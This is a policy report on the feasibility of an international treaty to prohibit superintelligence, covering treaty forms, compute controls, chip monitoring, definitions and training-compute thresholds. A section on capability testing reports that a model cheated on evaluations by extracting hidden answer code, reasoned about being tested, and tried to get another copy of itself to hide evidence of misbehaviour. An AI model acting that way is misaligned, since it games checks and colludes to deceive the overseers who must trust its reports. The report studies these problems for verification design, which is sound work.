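# The Feasibility of an International AI Non-Proliferation Treaty

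## What an AI non-proliferation treaty would have to do

An AI non-proliferation treaty would commit states to prohibit some category of advanced artificial intelligence, check that nobody is building it, and act against anyone who does. No such treaty exists. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several drafts and outlines, most of them concerning superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. These researchers and groups fear that people would lose control of such a system and that human extinction could follow.

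*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest model agreement, with commentary on each article. This report calls it the MIRI draft, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation that has warned of the danger from advanced AI for two decades. Scher and colleagues cite expert guesses of around a 10% chance that advanced AI causes extinction, though experts disagree widely about the figure. They argue that governments accept only much lower risks in other industries. They think a halt could also win support from people who do not fear extinction, because it would slow misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical upheaval.

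### Non-proliferation, bans, caps and pauses

Non-proliferation, strictly speaking, keeps a capability from spreading to states that lack it, without restricting the states that already have it. A universal ban applies to everyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, obliges every party to destroy its stocks. A cap permits an activity up to a stated quantity, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for the tonnage of battleships. A pause, or moratorium, is a ban with a date or a condition for ending it. Under confidence-building measures, states tell each other more than they otherwise would but accept no restrictions on what they do, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance.

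How much a treaty restricts the leading states depends heavily on which of these forms it takes. They give up little under non-proliferation, since it preserves their lead over other states. A ban would require them to stop as well, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their own draft. Most proposals for AI mix several forms. A cap on the computing power used to train a model bans any model that needs more, and a ban becomes a pause if the treaty specifies the conditions for lifting it.

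### The nuclear model

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the number of parties at 191. Five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but must not pass them on or help others to make them. Every other party promises never to acquire any. In return, those parties keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

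The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their commitments. Each state declares its nuclear material and where it is held. Inspectors then audit the accounts, take measurements, and install seals and cameras to detect the diversion of enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kg for plutonium. This system, called safeguards, began mostly as bookkeeping on declared material. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one led the agency to seek wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

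According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I of the draft is modelled on the first article of the NPT. Parties may not develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction do so, and they must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. Unlike the NPT, the draft lets no party keep a right to build what it prohibits. The two leading powers instead have a privileged role in running the agreement. The United States and China are the initial members of an Executive Council that decides by unanimity, so each has a veto. Possession would still be somewhat unequal, because the draft lets existing models keep running and a few countries have far better ones than the rest. Other states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, a rough counterpart of the NPT's right to civilian reactors.

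### How a model comes about

A modern AI system consists mostly of weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the system scores well on some measure, such as predicting the next word of a text, so developers do not write its behaviour line by line. After the first large training run, they usually add a shorter round, called post-training, that teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through hard problems. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference.

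Training and inference both consist of arithmetic on an enormous scale. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or group of chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" is the usual word for computing power in either sense.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format typical for training. GPT-4 was the first model whose training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, according to estimates MIRI cites. If an H100 sustained 40% of its peak speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds on one chip, or nearly 800 years. Sixteen chips would need about 50 years, and ten thousand could finish in about a month. This is why developers build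 clusters, which are groups of chips linked closely enough to work on one task, and why almost every treaty proposal bases its rules on large clusters and large runs.

### Where AI departs from the nuclear case

A treaty would have to govern how AI chips are used as well as who owns them, because the same chip can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. An H100 used to answer customer queries this week can be used in a prohibited training run next week, and the building will look the same from outside. Nuclear material is easier to classify. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, while a weapon needs about 90%, and an inspector with the right instrument can measure the difference. Enrichment plants are more like the AI case, since the same centrifuges can serve either purpose.

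Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments developed, the leading AI models come from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build them mostly with private money and for paying customers. A state that joined the treaty would therefore have to police some of its most valuable firms. Under the MIRI draft, it would also let inspectors from its main rival into those firms' facilities.

A treaty would also have to deal with copying, because a model, unlike a bomb, can be copied as a file. Anyone who steals the file containing a model's weights, or downloads it if the developer has released it as open weights, needs only the chips to run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and no later treaty could recall them. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards the treaty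 would also have to control inference, which would require far more intrusive checks on ordinary computer use.

### Why the proposals control compute

AI models depend on data, algorithms and compute, and nearly all the proposals build their controls on compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, gives five reasons for this. First, frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Second, large clusters are physical objects with a visible footprint. Third, an owner can keep others from using a chip, which is hard to do with a dataset or an idea. Fourth, compute can be counted. Fifth, few firms produce it, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Four of the five reasons also appear in *Computing Power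 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues that the board cites.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to produce. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because security features can be built into their hardware. Such features already let a modern phone report its location and make it unusable if stolen. Similar features in an AI chip could disclose its location, limit which other chips it connects to, or stop it when a licence runs out.

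Some of the five reasons will last longer than others. Chips will remain countable, but the industry may not stay concentrated beyond this decade. The link between compute and capability is already weakening. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. Nuclear safeguards don't face this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a basic bomb does not shrink in this way. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and concedes that a fixed limit might not stay useful for long. The UN board also points out that a developer can rent chips in a country outside the system.

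Controlling compute is still the most practical starting point anyone has proposed, because data and algorithms are even harder to inspect. But a treaty that controls compute alone would be effective only for a limited time, and the main proposals differ in how fully they address this problem.

### The main proposals

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware. It prohibits training runs above one threshold and requires approval and monitoring for those above a lower one. States must move all but very small clusters into monitored facilities, and a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips from the factory onwards. The parties also stop research that would make AI more capable in general or make violations harder to detect. The ban applies to every member, while non-members face non-proliferation measures: export controls on chips and chip-making machines, then sanctions, and as a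 last resort sabotage or military force against a project to build superintelligence. MIRI wants non-members covered because it thinks a halt by the United States and China alone would not last. It estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American–Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

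The proposed treaty is also a pause, though it could last decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Because Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing today, they propose to begin with confidence-building measures. In MIRI's proposed sequence, the United States and China would first renounce AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

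*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues, sets out a three-phase plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries first pass laws and create regulators at home. They then set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In the third phase, scientists use the time gained to work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. The plan would ban superintelligence, require licences for large training runs, and prohibit runs above a set cap. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own plan because it would put all frontier development under a single international body. He says he would endorse it but expects it to need more political will than his. Miotti and Wasil (2023) had drafted a moratorium that borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention in *An international treaty to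 implement a global compute cap*. By June 2026, Miotti (2026) was making the demand more bluntly, in an essay titled *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

Aguirre's own plan would cap both the total compute that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs. The second cap, which is unusual, limits inference because Aguirre wants to keep AI from operating too quickly as well as from becoming too powerful. For systems below the caps, he relies on law instead of prohibition. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Systems that lack one of the three would get milder treatment. The United States and China must first each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and the treaty then assures each that the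 other is keeping to that decision.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Pause Button", a temporary halt to all training above a compute threshold. The proposal is closer to a toolkit than a treaty text. It combines technical controls inside the chips, records that trace chips and their buyers, and legal limits on production and export, and the paper argues that the system would fail if any of these were missing. It compares enforcement to tax collection. A chip that blocks use beyond its quota is like payroll tax, which the employer withholds before the worker is paid. Seizing smuggled chips is like collecting arrears, and inspecting computing logs is like an audit.

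The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, has a different trigger. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains that states would agree now to pause later, once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judge the risks unacceptable. This should be easier to sign, since it requires little of the leading states until then. MIRI researchers argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so the warning may come after the model exists. The disagreement is about how good the tests are, and on present evidence a state that signed a conditional treaty would be risking a lot by relying on them.

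### Three monitoring tasks

Whatever form a treaty takes, once it limits compute its inspectors face the same practical problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the rules must be under control, and divide the work into three:

- keeping monitored chips compliant, so that no cluster the inspectors know about runs prohibited work;
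- bringing new chips under monitoring, from the factory to an approved facility;
- finding hidden chips, meaning those that already existed when the treaty began and that their owners did not declare.

The tasks depend on one another. The search for hidden chips covers a fixed, aging stock only if every new chip goes into a monitored facility; if new chips leak, the search never ends. If inspectors cannot tell what a known cluster is computing, they can insist that its owner cut the power. States have a similar fallback for new chips, since they can halt production at a handful of factories, but they have none for hidden chips.

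Koopmanschap and Barten also recorded which types of measure each of eight published proposals contains. Four of those proposals are among the plans above, and counting the entries for these four indicates which types have received the most attention.

| Proposal | Keeping monitored chips compliant (of 15 types) | Bringing new chips under monitoring (of 11) | Finding hidden chips (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
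| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The counts are crude, because a measure scores the same whether a proposal gives it a sentence or a chapter, and a plan with many measures may not work. But it still matters that two of the four plans contain none of the listed measures for finding a cluster that a state has decided to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to fail first as algorithms improve and the clusters worth hiding get smaller. Their analysis also assumes that each government enforces the rules honestly on its own soil, and it leaves open how the United States and China would verify that about each other.

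## Defining the prohibited systems by what they can do

Inspectors cannot look for prohibited work until the parties agree on what to prohibit. Most drafters start from capability, because they fear what superintelligence could do and care about chips only as a means of preventing it. They are far from agreeing on a wording. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could build it.

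### The published definitions

In their introduction, Scher and colleagues use the comparison with humans given earlier. Article II of their MIRI draft, which would bind states, instead defines the systems by whether they could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Some campaigners define the systems they want prohibited by both superior ability and loss of control. Miotti does so in the online magazine Persuasion, as does Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, defines superintelligence by comparing AI with humans, without reference to control.

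Two American bills also contain definitions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* to set up a federal testing programme, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* paraphrases its wording. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright and make a worldwide ban American policy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, gives a wider definition than the one Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted at the unveiling on 23 September 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

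| Text | Ability compared with people | Harm or loss of control | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article II | "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" | could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | both |
| Future of Life Institute | significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | none | one |
| Miotti in Persuasion | vastly more capable | fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions | all |
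| Browne for RUSI | vastly more capable in every domain | able to evade human oversight and control | both |
| Hawley's bill, from LegisLetter | matches or exceeds people in most domains | works alone for long periods and might modify itself to escape control | all |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | either |
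| Their bill, from Common Dreams | exceeds people in most domains | could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | either |

The differences in the last column greatly affect which systems each definition covers. A highly capable system that acts only when a person prompts it falls outside Hawley's definition because it lacks autonomy. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, a system is superintelligent if it merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, which models on sale today arguably do.

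AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a lower bar but no easier to apply. Scher and colleagues define it as a system at human level across all cognitive domains. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of AI, gave Astra record scores but declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If a treaty prohibited AGI, whether OpenAI was in breach might depend on whether Brockman's description or ARC Prize's was used.

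"Advanced AI" is an even looser term. Scher and colleagues use it for AI much more powerful than today's, so its meaning changes as AI improves. In Hawley's bill, as Congress Docket summarises it, the term covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold based on computation rather than ability. President Trump added to the confusion in September 2026 by ordering that American government documents call all AI "super intelligence".

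### Four hard cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, far outperforms people at one task and does nothing else. In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko recommended a five-level scale from Google DeepMind as the best definition of superintelligence. The scale runs from the ability of an unskilled person to superhuman performance. It grades narrow and general systems separately, so AlphaFold gets the top grade only as a narrow system. The definitions in the table also exclude AlphaFold.

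The MIRI draft could still cover a protein model, because a developer who breaks its training limits without authorisation is presumed to have been aiming for superintelligence. ESM3, a protein model released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP by its developers' count, just over the draft's limit of 10²⁴. The Coalition Technical Body could exempt such a project, as it could exempt medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but the United States or China could veto the exemption. In practice, then, the outcome would depend on a licensing decision and very little on the wording of Article II.

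It is unclear where a system ends when a modest model has good tools or many copies of it work in parallel. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Strands Agents, which publishes software for running AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on these games with its software and 30.16% without. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, though ARC Prize found a similar pattern with Astra, as described below. The MIRI draft defines AI as a "computational system", which is broad enough to include a model together with its tools and a thousand copies. But assembling these parts involves no training, so a state could obey every training limit and still put together a system that met the definition in Article II.

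Approval of a model also provides little evidence of what it will be able to do after someone changes it. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can add a skill or remove a safeguard at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. The Sanders–Casar summary covers systems that people "can easily" modify to show the prohibited capabilities, but the definition Common Dreams quoted omits those words. A court or treaty body would need to know what "easily" means in dollars, days or FLOP. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit on post-training, so approval of a model does not permit unlimited further training. Below the lowest threshold, however, anyone may alter a model without telling the technical body.

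Finally, suppose a system could break into almost any computer network but was weak at everything else. Definitions that compare a system with humans across most domains would not cover it. Whether the destruction test covered it would depend on a guess about how much harm an attacker can do through computers alone. Only the Sanders–Casar summary, which refers to undermining the US government, plausibly covers it. Real models now raise this problem. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos, an Anthropic model, broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Mythos is a general model, so it isn't a pure example, but an attacker wouldn't need its other abilities to do the damage.

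### The argument against a capability line

Scher and colleagues would themselves prefer to limit training according to what the resulting system can do. They use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities. The full argument against a capability line has four premises:

1. A ban has to take effect before training, because people can steal, copy or misuse a finished model.
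2. Nobody knows what a model can do until its training is over.
3. Test results depend on how the tester runs the model.
4. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

If all four are true, a treaty body would identify a prohibited system only once it existed, and even then unreliably.

Training takes weeks or months, but the premise about timing treats it as a single event. Under the MIRI draft, a party carrying out a monitored run must give the technical body checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, on request. If testers find worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs, so a ban can take effect partway through training. However, a checkpoint is a working model that someone could steal. It also lacks the post-training that brings out much of a model's ability, so testers would have to do a trial version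 of post-training or risk underestimating the final system.

Drafters who are unsure what a finished model will be able to do can leave a safety margin by setting the limit well below the level they think dangerous. Recent results suggest that the margin would have to be wide. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which outside testers reported on in June 2026, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra, released on 3 September, scored 62.7% under the same conditions. If a treaty body had set its limit at 30%, Sol would have been well below it, and the next model would have scored about twice the limit.

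Specialists also misjudged which abilities would come late. Before ARC Prize launched the test, its staff expected that AI would need more actions than people to solve a game, even when it succeeded. In its best setup for this measure, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. A wide margin prohibits more systems that would have been harmless, and how much would be lost by prohibiting them is as uncertain as the danger.

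### How much a score depends on the tester

A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

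| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A treaty that prohibited any model scoring above 50% would ban Astra at three settings of the Standard harness, allow it at the other three, and ban it at every setting of the Provider Adapter harness. Cost would not be a barrier to the higher scores, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000. Even experienced readers confuse the test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* partly corrects TNW's own coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the two scores came from different harnesses.

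A treaty could specify one harness in an annex, much as standards bodies specify how to measure a car's emissions. That would be fair between countries, but it would understate what a determined user can achieve. For a ban, the figure that matters is the highest score anyone can get, and it rises as people write better software. In July 2026, OpenAI showed that it could triple Sol's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history, without further training (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A model could therefore pass a test in June and fail it in August with the same weights. Approvals would need to expire, and inspectors would have to retest old models.

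METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, met a different difficulty with Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

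METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. A treaty that prohibited systems with horizons above 48 hours would need a clause on how to count cheating before anyone could say whether Sol was legal. It isn't obvious what that clause should say. A software buyer has good reason to count an exploit as a failure, but an inspector worried about cyber attack might count it as proof of the ability the treaty prohibits.

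METR's staff still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied. Experts can often roughly estimate a model's capabilities even when no single score is reliable. Such an estimate may be good enough for a company deciding whether to release a product, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would have good reason to dispute it.

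### Models that recognise a test

METR also found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because misbehaviour this open suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model behaved well, METR would lose that reassurance, because testers could not tell whether the developers had fixed the problem or the model had learned to evade detection. METR thinks that tests before release cannot settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

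Testers can make concealment harder. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without some of the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR also wants developers to avoid training against the chain of thought, because this could teach a model to hide its intentions there. But METR's access depended on OpenAI's consent, and treaty inspectors would need a right to it. OpenAI also reviewed the report before publication and had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions. Inspectors would also have to consider a simpler deception, in which a government hands over a deliberately weakened copy of a model and keeps the real one.

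Some of these difficulties are easier to handle if the treaty names particular dangerous abilities, often called red lines, instead of superhuman ability in general. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as capabilities that developers would have to remove under federal supervision, and Casar has said that the bill also prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. A tester checking a red line only has to establish whether a model has that ability, rather than compare the model with the whole of human cognition. A red line on cyberattacks would also cover the lopsided hacking system, which most general definitions miss.

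Capability tests can show that a system has crossed a red line, but not that it is safely below it. One clear demonstration is enough to show a crossing. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without help, it has the ability, regardless of which harness the tester used or what the model recognised about its situation. A failure proves much less, because a better harness or a more cooperative model might have succeeded. The tests are therefore useful for stopping a run that another rule has allowed, which is how the MIRI draft uses them, but they are a poor basis for permitting a developer to start one. The conditional treaty described earlier relies on them more heavily, as the trigger for its pause.

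### Definitions by purpose and by date

Arms control treaties can define a prohibited item without measuring what it can do. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The chlorine that a waterworks uses legally becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. The convention also lists chemicals that parties must declare, but the prohibition covers unlisted chemicals too. It already applied to the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although the parties didn't add Novichoks to the lists until 2019.

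A similar test for AI would prohibit any project that aims at superintelligence, whatever its size or method. Evidence would be easy to find today because several leading companies state that aim publicly, but they would stop once it became illegal. Inspectors would then have to infer a project's aim from what it did. The MIRI draft's presumption about unauthorised training works this way, treating an oversized run as proof of the aim, much as an inspector might treat forty tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient at a small paint factory as proof of a weapons project.

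Defining prohibited systems by their purpose suits AI less well in another respect. Chlorine becomes a weapon only when someone decides to use it as one, but Scher and colleagues fear a system that would be dangerous whatever its makers intended. As a precedent for banning a technology in advance, they cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They point out that such wording would not stop anyone from making the prohibited technology by accident, so Article I of their draft also prohibits activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, even if nobody involved wants to build it.

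The NPT avoids the problem of measurement almost entirely. It does not define a nuclear weapon, and relies instead on whether a state had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which was easy to establish because tests are hard to hide. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, after the cut-off, so no state could rush a test to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The cut-off is also rigid. India tested a device in 1974, so it cannot join as a nuclear-weapon state, however long it keeps its weapons.

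An AI treaty could use a date to separate exempt models from prohibited ones. The MIRI draft treats models differently if they were created before the agreement enters into force. Under that rule, if negotiations took two years, every developer would have a reason to finish its largest training runs before they ended. A date in the past, as in the NPT, would remove that incentive, but the parties would then have to decide what to do with models finished between that date and the treaty's entry into force.

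### Models that already exist

A strict capability ban would apply to old models as well as new ones. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill includes supervised destruction of any superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament, would prohibit both developing and operating such systems. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills of this kind rarely become law. A government could enforce destruction against a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, because inspectors would know where to look and whom to hold responsible.

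The MIRI draft instead lets people keep using existing models but limits how far anyone may retrain them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. As with DeepSeek's R1, no treaty could recall those files, which are on an unknown number of disks in many countries and run without contacting their developers.

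Running such a model would be legal and largely invisible. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold DeepSeek's R1, whose 671 billion parameters need about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The same chips could retrain an open model for about a week before reaching the level at which the owner must notify anyone. Improving the harness requires no training, and the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters. The exempt models would therefore keep getting more capable after the treaty began, though how much more is hard to estimate.

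The stock of open models also grows while governments negotiate. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish their weights, so the best open models probably trail the frontier by about six months, which is MIRI's estimate for China as a whole. Whatever those models can do on the day a treaty takes effect will stay available to anyone with the chips to run them. If the gap stays at six months, then after each half-year of delay the best open models will roughly match the frontier models from the start of that half-year.

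## Defining the prohibited systems by training compute

A limit on training compute lets inspectors judge a training run before it starts, without having to predict what the finished model will be able to do. The developer declares the size of the model and the amount of training data, and anyone can calculate the total compute from those two numbers. However, compute is only a rough guide to ability, and the relationship between the two changes every year.

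### How to count a training run

The standard estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model reads during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the model, and the training program then uses about four more operations as it works backwards to calculate how the parameter should change.

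Take a model with 70 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations would exceed the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ but fall below the 10²⁵ threshold that several other proposals and the European Union use. Inspectors could check the declared figure against the hardware. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish the run in about 18 days, so if a cluster of that size stayed busy for three months, inspectors would need an explanation.

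In the formula, N should include only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Using all 671 billion parameters would give a total about 18 times too high.

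Number formats also matter, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers therefore can't count each operation as half of one.

A less obvious gap in the draft is that its articles on definitions and training limit single runs but have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could stop just below the reporting level, save the weights and resume training from them in a new run. Inspectors would probably treat this as one run, but the text should say so. California's law on frontier models already has a similar rule, which includes in the compute total any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model.

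### Where the lines are

Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the training compute limits from the four proposals that specify any. The table lists these limits alongside three laws, which impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain size but do not prohibit any systems.

| Text | Duties or licensing above (training FLOP) | Prohibition above (training FLOP) | Limits on processing speed |
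|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10²⁵ | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, prohibition above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, prohibition above 10²⁰ |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none | none |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | none | none |
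| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | none | none |

Under the EU Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The two American laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it. The speed limits of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s equal the combined peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, respectively.

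The table below gives figures for six known models to show what these numbers mean in practice. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B come from their developers, DeepSeek and Meta. The other four are outside estimates.

| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | yes | no | no | no |
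| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no | no |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no | no |
| GPT-5 | about 7 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes | yes | no |

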